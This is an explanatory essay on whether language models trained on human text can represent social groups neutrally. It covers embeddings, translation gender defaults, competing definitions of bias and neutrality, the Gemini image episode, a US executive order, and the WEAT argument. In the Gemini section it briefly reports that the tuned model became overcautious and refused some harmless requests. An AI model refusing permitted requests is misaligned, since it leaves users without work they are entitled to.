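# Can models that learn from human text represent social categories neutrally?

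## How models learn about groups of people from text

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and translation services increasingly do too. Everything a model learns about the word "nurse" comes from sentences in which people used it. Those sentences also contain information about nurses, such as where they work, how tired they are, and whether the writer called one "he" or "she". The model learns words like "woman", "immigrant" and "pensioner" the same way, so in learning how the words are used, it also learns what people habitually write about those groups. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) points out that employers already use language models to help screen job candidates. These habits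 can therefore affect people who wrote none of the text.

### Words as lists of numbers

Computers work on numbers, so a model uses numbers to stand for each word, passage or concept. These numbers, which the model uses in its later computation, are a representation. A simple kind is the embedding, which gives each word one list of numbers (a vector), so that words people use in similar ways have vectors that are close together.

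One way to build embeddings is to record, for each word in a body of text, how often every other word appears within a few places of it. "Nurse" gets high counts for "ward" and "shift" and almost none for "carburettor". The full table is enormous and mostly zeros, so an algorithm compresses each row to a few hundred numbers while keeping similar rows similar. Another way is to train a program to predict missing words. The program starts with random numbers for every word, uses the numbers of the neighbouring words to fill a gap in a sentence, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. "Nurse" and "midwife" fit many of the same gaps, so the adjustments gradually move their vectors together.

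Neither procedure contains any notion of meaning, but words with similar meanings tend to have similar neighbours. A reply under Princeton CITP's 2016 blog post *Language necessarily contains human biases* makes this point by quoting the linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". The paper behind that post, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), used ready-made embeddings from a program called GloVe, which had processed about 840 billion words of web text and produced 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct words.

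Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is the usual measure of how close they are. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, which count how often the word appears near "ward" and near "shift". If the vectors are (4, 3) for "nurse", (8, 6) for "doctor" and (0, 5) for "mechanic", their lengths are 5, 10 and 5.

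- "Nurse" and "doctor": (4 × 8 + 3 × 6) / (5 × 10) = 1
- "Nurse" and "mechanic": (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.6

Cosine similarity compares only the direction of two vectors, not their length. In this toy example, "doctor" is twice as frequent as "nurse", but their vectors point in exactly the same direction, so the pair gets the maximum score.

An association is the measured closeness of two concepts in an embedding. To find how strongly an occupation is associated with women, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took its average cosine similarity with words like "woman", "sister" and "her" and subtracted its average cosine similarity with "man", "brother" and "his". The result is a number rather than a claim about people in that occupation, though a system that uses the embedding may produce such claims.

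An embedding of this kind is limited because it gives each word a single vector for all its uses. The man's name "Will" shares a vector with the auxiliary verb "will", and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to discard the least name-like fifth of their names to reduce this problem. Modern language models avoid it. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) describes the progression from programs that count word sequences, through embeddings with one fixed vector per word, to language models, which adjust each vector to the whole sequence around it. Such a model starts with a fixed vector for "nurse" and revises it layer by layer using the other words, so the result differs between "the nurse took off his coat" and "she nursed a grudge". There is therefore no single place to look for what a modern model has learned about nurses. An association may appear in one sentence and disappear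 in another where the text already gives the relevant fact, such as the nurse's gender.

### Predicting the next word

Language models get their representations as a by-product of one exercise, repeated over trillions of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be a piece of a word). Training then compares those probabilities with the word the writer actually used. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, and a small adjustment to the model's internal numbers reduces it. Borchmann notes that this pushes predictions towards the frequencies in the text, and a small case shows why. Say that after "The nurse said that", nine writers in ten continue with "she" and one with "he". A model that gives "she" a probability of p, and "he" the rest, pays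 on average −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p). That sum is smallest at p = 0.9, where it comes to about 0.33. An even-handed p of 0.5 costs 0.69. The penalty takes no account of whether the nine writers were right about nurses, or whether they approved of what they described. (A model might still come to track such things, if tracking them helps it predict. Whether models do is a matter for experiment.)

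A base model has had only this training. It is designed only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) gave a base model, Apertus-8B-Base, the opening "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a" with various first names in the gap. The opening mentions nothing about the person except a degree and a name. After names such as Lisa and Barbara, the prominent continuations included "nurse", at about 18%, and "teacher", at about 16%. After Robert and Charles, they included "professional soccer player" and "professional musician".

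Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on examples, ratings or rules. OLMo 3, a model family whose developer publishes the data and the intermediate versions, shows the usual steps. The base model trains first on about 2.1 million instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferable, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check, with a reward for correct answers. Gadhia and colleagues had each version write short life stories of imaginary workers. They couldn't simply instruct the base model, so they gave it a first-person description that broke off at the start of the story for it to continue. Post-training changed how often the imaginary worker was a woman but left the base model's occupational stereotypes in place.

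### What people write about people

A social category is a grouping of people that societies use, such as gender, race, age, class or occupation. Convention decides part of who belongs. Different places have different rules about whether a woman who changed countries forty years ago is still an immigrant, or whether a man who cuts his friends' hair for money is a hairdresser. Record-keepers also influence how categories are defined. Gadhia and colleagues, for example, treated gender as having two values because the US labour statistics they wanted for comparison do. Social categories also come with expectations about what members are like, and often about how they should behave, whereas a word like "granite" involves very little convention or expectation.

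The text that models learn from is a lopsided record of all this, starting with who writes it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wrote that web collections are "not representative of any one population" and suspected that theirs leaned American. *AI Translation and Linguistic Colonialism* (2026), a talk posted on the blog Erkan's Field Diary, repeats estimates that English made up about 93% of the training text of GPT-3 and about 90% of that of LLaMA 2. Both models are old and the figures are second-hand. But if the figures are roughly right, most of the text those models had about Turkish nurses, for example, was in English.

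Whom people write about and the grammar of their language can also skew the text models learn from. In the instruction-and-response collection for OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues found that most of the fifteen occupations they studied were mentioned mainly in connection with men, although the collection held slightly more female-coded than male-coded words overall. Spanish writers normally use the masculine *los investigadores* for a mixed group of researchers, so masculine forms are more common in Spanish text than the number of men in it would suggest.

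Writers also leave out what they expect readers to assume. Someone who thinks of nurses as women is more likely to write "male nurse" than "female nurse", so a program that estimated proportions from these phrases would get them backwards. Writers may also mention an association in order to complain about it. Harald Korneliussen, a reader commenting on the Princeton post, worried that a rant against the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it once the rant entered the training text. He is surely right about methods that count neighbouring words, since "men", "programming" and related words appear near each other whether the writer is reporting the link, defending it or deploring it. A model that adjusts its representations to the whole sentence could in principle do better.

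### "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire."

Turkish has one third-person singular pronoun, *o*, which speakers often drop. Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal (2024) explain in *Gender Bias and Contextual Sensitivity in Machine Translation* that it can mean "he", "she" or "it". "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." means that one person is a doctor and another is a nurse, without specifying either person's gender. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reported that in 2016 Google Translate turned this into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

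They then tested 50 occupations. Google Translate used "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender association of each occupation's GloVe vector predicted the pronoun almost perfectly. This matters because GloVe and Google Translate were separate systems built for different jobs, and the obvious thing they had in common was that both learned from human text.

The system's pronouns could be read as descriptions, guesses or prescriptions. Description is the least convincing reading if it means describing the two people, since nothing in the Turkish indicates their sex. The pronouns could instead be read as describing the professions, with more men among doctors and more women among nurses. But a system that always outputs the likelier pronoun turns a 60% majority into 100% of its sentences, and the likelier pronoun need not match the majority in the workforce. In *Gender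 Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) put 1,827 sentences in Basque, which also lacks grammatical gender, through fifteen translation systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate. They compared the Spanish and French translations with official employment figures for the Basque Country. Every system favoured masculine forms. Women hold 96.5% of housekeeping jobs there, yet "housekeeper" came out masculine about 24 times as often as the figures would predict. For Spanish, the correlation between the share of feminine translations and the share of women in the job ranged from almost nothing (0.07) to a moderate 0.49, the latter for GPT-5. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine. Murillo and colleagues attribute the masculine default to its frequency in the training data and its role in Spanish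 and French grammar, which are only loosely related to who holds which jobs.

"Guessing" describes the mechanism better. When the source text does not specify a person's sex but the English translation needs a pronoun, the system uses the one its training made most probable. But a reader who sees "He is a doctor" cannot tell whether the source specified a man or the system guessed.

The pair contains no "should", but prescription can't be ruled out, because people write about jobs partly according to their views of who belongs in them. Prescription is harder to overlook in an example from Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal, in which ChatGPT translated Turkish sentences about an unnamed person so that a man was very angry and a woman was crying. Employment statistics don't cover crying, but there are many old rules about which sex may cry in public, and a pronoun learned from text could partly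 reflect both the behaviour and the rules.

Since December 2018, Google has translated "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" instead of guessing the gender. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a later version that produces one translation, checks whether it has introduced a gender, and if so rewrites it with the other. Johnson counts as bias any gender choice that is "unspecified in the source". By that standard, the new method removed 95% of the bias in Turkish-to-English translation, compared with 60% for the previous one. Murillo and colleagues instead compare translations with the workforce, and the two standards can conflict. If a system wrote "she" for nurses as often as nurses are women, it would match the workforce, but Johnson would still count every gender it added as bias.

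The two-answer fix still has limits. Google offers paired translations only for single words and, in fewer languages, for short phrases and sentences, according to one of its help pages. The old defaults persist in longer or less tidy text. In *GENDER RESOLUTION IN GOOGLE TRANSLATE AND CHATGPT*, Oprea (2025) tested 175 ambiguous sentences and found that both systems repeatedly favoured the masculine, though ChatGPT offered an alternative more often. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested sentences that mention two people in six genderless languages, including Turkish. They found that Google Translate and a 2023 version of GPT-4 used male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones in contexts of leadership and professional success. Post-training seems to help somewhat. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that it reduces the masculine default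 in language models and improves their use of context.

Showing a pair of pronouns settles what the user sees but leaves two harder questions about what the model has learned. The first is whether a representation learned from human text can be neutral, in any of the several senses of the word, about the people in that text, or whether bias is part of what words mean, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues held. The second is whether a model trained on millions of sentences about nurses can separate the fact that most nurses are women from the opinion that nurses should be women.

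## What "neutral" could mean

Whether a representation can be neutral depends on what "neutral" means, and people who ask for neutral models want at least five different things.

- A representation is *accurate* if its associations match the facts about the world. It links nurses with women as strongly as the share of women among nurses warrants, and no more.
- It is *equal* if groups have the same associations with a trait, whatever the facts. "Nurse" then lies as close to "man" as it does to "woman".
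- It is *category-blind* if nobody can recover the group from it. Someone with all the model's numbers for a person could guess that person's sex no better than someone who knew only how many men and women there were.
- It is *non-evaluative* if it covers how a group is without ranking the group or including a view of how it should be.
- It is *free of a standpoint* if it depends on no particular social position or set of values, so that different writers and engineers would have arrived at the same numbers. (Some philosophers hold that no description of people could pass this test.)

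A model can be both accurate and equal only where the groups are alike. Where they differ, it can either reflect the difference or remove it. Category-blindness is stricter than equality. A model may register that a passage is about a woman and still give her the same chance of being a surgeon as a man, which makes it equal but not blind. A blind model is also equal, because if the numbers representing a person contain no information about sex, nothing calculated from those numbers alone can differ on average between the sexes.

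Blindness also conflicts with accuracy. Suppose a model could tell from any passage exactly who was a nurse. Most nurses are women, so learning from the model that someone was a nurse would make it easier to guess that person's sex, and the representation would not be blind. To keep it blind, an engineer would have to make the model worse at identifying nurses.

### A pronoun for the nurse

Suppose that 87% of nurses are women, and that 95% of the gendered pronouns for nurses in a model's training text are "she". The model has to continue the words "the nurse said that", and nothing earlier indicates the nurse's sex. If the only options for now are "she" and "he", what probability should "she" get?

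The table applies three answers to 10,000 nurses, 8,700 women and 1,300 men. The model picks each pronoun at random, in the proportion given. The penalty is the quantity that training minimises, averaged over the invented text.

| Probability of "she" | Average penalty | Nurses called "he" | Women called "he" | Men called "she" | Wrong pronouns in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 500 | 435 | 1,235 | 1,670 |
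| 0.87 | 0.23 | 1,300 | 1,131 | 1,131 | 2,262 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5,000 | 4,350 | 650 | 5,000 |

Training pushes the model towards 0.95, which matches the text. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should probably use that figure. But it is wrong as a description of real nurses, because 1,300 of them are men and the figure implies only 500.

A probability of 0.87 for "she" matches the actual share of women among nurses, and the loss in prediction is small. But someone has to choose which country and decade to match, since that share varies by both. A probability of 0.87 also produces more wrong pronouns than 0.95 does. A system that always writes "she" makes the fewest errors, 1,300, but all of them are about men. "Accurate" can therefore mean getting the overall mix right or being right about as many individuals as possible, and here those aims conflict.

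With a probability of 0.5 for "she", every nurse has the same even chance of getting the wrong pronoun, and neither sex is the default, but the profession depicted looks nothing like the real one. Other probabilities could also count as equal. Suppose that 40% of all gendered pronouns in the text are "she" (another invented figure). If "nurse" had no connection with gender, "she" would make up 40% of the gendered pronouns that follow it. The two pronouns would not be equally likely after "nurse", but the two groups would be treated equally in another sense, because a "she" in the text would be as likely as a "he" to refer to a nurse.

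The remaining option is to avoid gender by using "they" or a sentence that needs no pronoun. This meets the standard Johnson applied to Google's translations, because it adds nothing to the source. It also avoids misgendering anyone by guessing. However, readers may take "they" to mean several people, and in Spanish the noun forces a choice between *enfermera* and *enfermero*. If an earlier sentence mentioned the nurse's sex, avoiding gender loses that information. And a model that writes "they" may still represent "nurse" as very close to "she", so a gender-free answer is not evidence of category-blindness.

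None of these options determines whether the model is non-evaluative, since a model could assign any of the probabilities and still treat male nurses as faintly ridiculous. None is obviously free of a standpoint either, because each depends on somebody's choice of text, workforce or grammar, and on the decision to count two genders. The best option seems to depend on the task. For stories set in present-day hospitals, 0.87 is a strong choice. For a real nurse whose sex the system doesn't know, avoiding gender is better, and there is a decent case for using 0.5 in a careers leaflet.

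### Biased compared with what?

The word "biased" needs a standard just as "neutral" does. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is biased, while one that errs by two degrees in either direction is only unreliable, because its errors aren't systematic. Whether a model is biased also depends on the norm. A probability of 0.95 is eight percentage points above the share in the invented workforce but equal to the share in the invented text, so it is biased by the first norm and unbiased by the second. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it is biased, because they disagree about which norm applies.

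Researchers also switch between different kinds of norm, often without noticing. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, separates the value-neutral, statistical senses of "bias" from the moral one, a distinction she takes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). Either kind of bias can occur without the other. For example, if researchers pin a survey's sign-up sheet high on a noticeboard, they will recruit too many tall people, which biases the sample statistically but wrongs nobody.

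A procedure can also be unfair without statistical error, though this is less familiar. For the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to classes in alphabetical order, and then hired teachers too slowly. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The class lists were accurate and the procedure did not use race. But in US census figures that Stinson analysed, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Surname initials acted as a proxy, which is a feature that carries information about a social category without naming it.

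The slogan in Stinson's title comes from British students who protested in 2020 after an algorithm set their grades in place of cancelled exams. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results, so a student at a school that had never produced an A* could not get one, however good that student's own record was. Stinson objects that a grade should reflect individual achievement, which even an accurate record of the school doesn't measure. A system that calls every nurse "she" makes the same kind of mistake about each male nurse.

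Friedman and Nissenbaum equate bias in the moral sense with unfair discrimination, and they sort it by source. *Preexisting* bias exists in society or in the designers before anyone builds the system, as when writers rarely mention male nurses. *Technical* bias comes from the design. For example, a translation program might always output the likelier pronoun. *Emergent* bias appears when people use the system. A system that learned from American text might work fairly well in Ohio but badly in a country where most nurses are men.

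Real cases don't always fit one of these categories. Stinson's example is Street Bump, an app that detected potholes through drivers' phones and so sent repair crews towards neighbourhoods where more people owned smartphones. This skew could come from existing inequality, the choice of technology, or a mismatch between the app and its users. Knowing the source helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it can't establish that anything needs fixing. Friedman and Nissenbaum decide that by judging whether the outcome is unfair.

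### Two assumptions about data

People often choose different norms because they believe different things about how the data came about. Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian explain this in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), which discusses decisions such as college admissions. A college cannot directly observe the qualities that ought to matter, such as a student's potential, so it relies on things it can observe, such as test scores.

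Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about how observations relate to people's underlying qualities. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that observations show people more or less as they are. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups are alike in the underlying qualities, so any gap between their scores comes from distortion between the quality and its measurement. They also allow a weaker reading of the second assumption, in which groups may differ but the decision should ignore the difference because its causes lie outside people's control.

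Each assumption favours a different procedure. If scores are faithful, fairness means treating applicants with similar scores similarly, and evening out the groups' results would be unfair to some individuals. If the groups are alike in the underlying quality, treating similar scores similarly passes on the distortion in the scores, and fairness means evening out the results. Friedler and colleagues argue that no procedure can guarantee fairness under both assumptions. We also can't tell from the data which assumption is right, because nobody observes the underlying quality.

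The first assumption supports the accurate sense of "neutral" for representations. If 87% of nurses are women because more women want to be nurses, then 0.87 reflects a real difference in what people want. The second assumption supports the equal sense. If men would be just as willing and able to nurse without the effects of ridicule, schooling and hiring, then the 87% figure is itself a distorted measurement, and 0.5 is closer to people's underlying willingness and ability.

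The argument for equality works better for some questions than for others, though. If men and women are equally suited to nursing, that is a good reason to give them the same score when a model assesses who could become a nurse, but not a reason to think that half of today's nurses are men. Someone who fully accepts that "we're all equal" can still want 0.87 for describing today's nurses and 0.5 for advising school-leavers. A model with a single fixed association between "nurse" and "she" can't provide both.

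### Gemini's Founding Fathers

Google ran into this problem with images in February 2024, when users noticed that its Gemini chatbot depicted the US Founding Fathers as people of colour. Gemini had been able to generate images of people for about three weeks. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*), and Google switched the feature off.

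Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people when users asked for football players or someone walking a dog, partly because its users live all over the world. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

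Google was therefore using two standards. It wanted something like equality for an unspecified dog-walker, with no ethnicity treated as the default, and accuracy for people in a particular historical setting. Each standard is defensible in its place, but the first was applied where the second belonged. The episode is weak evidence of what the underlying model had learned from its data, because on Google's account the problem came from tuning it had added on purpose.

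Stanford Law School's *AI Fairness Through Difference Awareness* uses the same images to argue against "unfettered blindness to demographic circumstance". Daniel Ho and his co-authors want models that can treat groups differently when the context calls for it. "Blindness" is slightly misleading here. The system was insensitive to context, but it had to represent ethnicity in order to deliberately vary the ethnicity of the people it drew.

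The Founding Fathers are also an easy case, because they were particular men and portraits of them survive. "A Viking" or "a Roman soldier in Britain" could be any member of a population, so accuracy means matching that population's proportions, which historians can only estimate. For "a nurse", with no date or place, even the population is unspecified.

### An order for "ideological neutrality"

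On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which restricts the language models that US federal agencies may buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), refers to the Gemini images without naming Google and sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

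Truth-seeking is neutrality in the sense of accuracy, at least for factual questions. Ideological neutrality is harder to classify, and the order's examples of bad behaviour violate different standards. One model changed the race of the Founding Fathers, which is a failure of accuracy. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, which is a failure of equality. A third maintained that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, a value judgement that a non-evaluative model would not have made.

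The two principles can also conflict. The order defines DEI to include both suppressing facts about race or sex and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. But how far unconscious bias affects hiring is partly a factual question, and a model can hardly answer it truthfully without using the concept. DEI is also the only dogma the order names, and it comes from one side of American politics, so the order is hard to read as a demand for freedom from any standpoint. A defender could reply that "such as" leaves the list open and that the order was written in response to particular failures. That is a fair point about the order's legal reach, but it doesn't make the choice of example neutral.

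The order's wording leaves much undecided in the nurse example. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.95 because it learned that figure from its text contains no judgment that a developer *intentionally* encoded, so the ban on encoding judgments doesn't obviously apply. A developer who moved the figure to 0.5 might be engaging in the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" that the order objects to. Moving it to 0.87 would also be deliberate manipulation, but it would bring the figure closer to the facts. The order's truth-seeking principle doesn't clearly settle the matter, because it covers requests for factual information or analysis, and a request for a story about a nurse is neither.

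The order remains in force, though officials have reworded it considerably in carrying it out. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". His memo relies mainly on disclosure. Sellers must provide documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training and risks, and agencies may ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests. One method he suggests is comparing a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics, which tests equality rather than accuracy. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

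The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, changed its contract terms more than once. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* records that the March 2026 draft named DEI as a prohibited dogma, while the June draft referred only to "ideological dogma". Will's (2026) *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final clause, which took effect on 19 October, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government still sets the standard, because it keeps the right to test for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses.

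The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original. Its purchasing office told the armed services on 20 October that compliance was mandatory and supplied template contract language on both principles. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that each part of the department may adapt that language to each purchase, so two parts could hold the same model to differently worded requirements.

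## The argument that bias is part of meaning

A requirement that language models be neutral makes sense only if a model can meet it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued in 2016 that a system which learns from human text will inevitably pick up human prejudices. Their draft, which also reported the Turkish translations of "doctor" and "nurse", makes an argument that comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

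1. The meaning of a word is the way people use it, and a system learns that meaning from regularities in text.
2. Those regularities include a culture's associations, such as the ones between flowers and pleasantness or between women and the home.
3. An algorithm cannot tell harmful associations from harmless ones, because an association counts as a prejudice only on account of the harm people do when they act on it.
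4. Therefore, a system that learns the language also learns the prejudice.

"Bias" has an unusually wide sense here. Narayanan explained on the Princeton CITP blog that he and his two coauthors meant it "in a morally neutral sense", which covers any expectation that a person or machine picks up from experience, such as expecting "butter" after "bread and". They kept the word "prejudice" for biases that society finds unacceptable. This definition allowed them to write that "bias is meaning" and that nobody can use language meaningfully without it.

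The draft's title said that what machines learn from language "necessarily" contains human biases. The final version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan), published in *Science* in April 2017, dropped that word from the title. It also dropped the sentence "bias is meaning" and claimed only that the contexts of words "capture much of what we mean by meaning". It applied the word "prejudiced" to actions instead of associations, so a list of numbers could contain a stereotype, but only something a person or system does could be prejudiced. Bryson wrote afterwards that she and her coauthors were "all slightly mortified by bits of" the draft. They didn't retreat very far, since the *Science* version still predicts that any system able to understand and produce language will acquire objectionable associations in the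 process.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Their evidence came from adapting the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological test in which people sort words into groups as fast as they can. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share another. In the next round, flowers go with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words, and psychologists use the difference in speed to measure association.

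The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity in place of speed. It needs two lists of target words, X and Y (say, flowers and insects), and two lists of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant words). Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine similarity of w with the words in A − average cosine similarity of w with the words in B

The effect size, d, compares the scores of the two target lists:

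d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across X and Y together

Suppose there are only two flowers and two insects, with these invented similarities:

| Word | Average similarity to pleasant words | Average similarity to unpleasant words | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| daisy | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| moth | 0.17 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| wasp | 0.12 | 0.26 | −0.14 |

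The flowers average 0.08 and the insects −0.08, a gap of 0.16. The standard deviation measures how widely the four scores spread around their overall average of zero. It is the square root of (0.14² + 0.02² + 0.02² + 0.14²) / 4, or 0.10. The effect size is the gap divided by the standard deviation, 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers also split the target words into two equal groups in other ways and calculated how often the new groups differed by more than the original groups. For the 25 flower words and 25 insect words, this happened in about one in ten million splits.

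Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests of this kind on the GloVe embeddings and found the expected association every time. Four of the results appear below beside the human studies that the tests replicated.

| Association | People tested | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European-American names with pleasant words, African-American names with unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
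| Male names with career words, female names with family words | about 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's names with unpleasant | about 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

They also tested the names from a hiring experiment in which two economists answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In GloVe, the same names differed in pleasantness with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant words. This is consistent with employers and embeddings sharing an association, but it can't show that employers learned theirs from language.

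The researchers warn against comparing the web's effect size of 1.81 with the 0.72 for people in the study, because the "subjects" of WEAT are words rather than people. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the web is two and a half times as sexist as those people. The effect size also measures how cleanly two lists separate rather than how far apart they are. If every flower scored 0.001 and every insect scored 0, the effect size would be 2, the highest possible, even though the difference is tiny.

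The results are also relative. Adding 0.2 to every score in the invented example would leave the effect size at 1.6, even though the wasp would then lean towards the pleasant words. So the figure of 1.41 shows only that African-American names lean less towards the pleasant words than European-American names do, not that they are closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. Bryson (2017), in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*, makes a similar point about the IAT, which compares whole sets of pairings and can't isolate one of them.

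Even with these limits, the results count against GloVe being neutral in the *equal* sense, since the groups plainly don't have the same associations. The results for names also suggest that the embeddings are not *non-evaluative*, because "pleasant" is a judgement. They have no bearing on whether the embeddings are *accurate*, as there is no fact about which names are pleasant. (Jobs are another matter, and the same paper found that the gender associations of occupations track employment figures closely.)

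A simple system can reproduce such associations directly in its output. The draft describes a hypothetical program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words. Replacing a European-American actor's name with an African-American one in a review would tend to lower its rating.

These findings all concern embeddings available in 2016, which gave each word one fixed vector. The researchers got similar results from a second set of embeddings, which a different program had built from Google News. WEAT has outlasted the systems it was made for. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, used it in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025).

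Ten successful tests on English embeddings are good evidence that machines learn cultural associations from text, but they can't show that every system must learn them. The argument for that stronger conclusion depends on its claims about meaning and about what an algorithm can distinguish.

### Is "male" part of what "doctor" means?

Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist who studies language, doubted that embeddings capture only meaning. Two months before the draft appeared, he wrote in nlpers' *Language bias and black sheep* (2016) that nobody would say "nurse" means "female", and he called the link between them a "non-meaning-effect". In a comment on Princeton CITP's post, he accepted that "doctor" and "male" are correlated but couldn't see gender as part of the definition of "doctor". He also suspected that the argument was circular, because if "meaning" covers every regularity in how people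 use a word, then biases are part of meaning by definition and no experiment is needed to show it.

Ordinary usage supports Daumé's view. "My doctor is a woman" makes sense as it stands, while "my bachelor uncle and his wife" needs some explaining. People also don't have to relearn the word "doctor" if the share of women among doctors rises from a third to a half.

Bryson conceded in a reply that "Maybe it's going too far to say that all bias is meaning," but still held that a word's meaning consists entirely of people's expectations about how it will be used. On this view, expectations also tie some words to the objects they refer to. The concession is significant because the draft had said that removing bias from embeddings necessarily harms meaning. If only some biases are part of meaning, an engineer could in principle remove the others without harming it.

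Another commenter defended the draft by appealing to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who denied that anyone can draw a line between regularities of the language and those of the world. If Quine was right, Daumé can't rely on a general distinction between definitions and correlations. But some cases can be clear even if the line is blurred. "Married bachelor" seems to contradict a definition, while "female doctor" seems only to go against a correlation.

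The historian Ben Schmidt (2016) makes a different objection in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, arguing that the draft moves from similarity between vectors to similarity in meaning without justification. Embeddings are compressed tables of which words occur together, so they can't prove a theory of meaning unless one already accepts that such tables contain meanings. Borchmann has since defended something close to Bryson's position, drawing on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, for whom a language is everything people say and write. On this account, a model can use "justice" correctly if it has mastered the word's connections with "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of others. This is plausible for "justice", but it doesn't settle which connections a competent user of the word needs and which are just common.

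The argument probably doesn't need a theory of meaning to show that models learn bias. A model trained to predict ordinary text will tend to link "nurse" with "she", whether or not gender is part of what "nurse" means. But the argument does need such a theory to show that removing the link would harm the model's understanding of the word. If gender is not part of the meaning of "nurse", a model without the link would predict some sentences worse but could understand the word just as well.

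### Tigers, hunters and nurses

The philosopher Hilary Putnam offers a better reason to count some associations as part of knowing a word. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he separates what a word applies to from what a speaker has to know. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they still refer to elms when they say "elm", because other people can tell the difference and because of what elms really are. But a speaker has to know something about tigers to have acquired the word "tiger", and someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger doesn't know enough.

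According to Putnam, to know the word "tiger" a speaker needs a "stereotype", a conventional idea of what tigers are like that includes their stripes. The stereotype needn't be true. An albino tiger is still a tiger, and the stereotype of a witch includes pacts with Satan. What a speaker must know also varies between cultures. Putnam imagines a people who would say that anyone unable to recognise an elm doesn't know the word for it.

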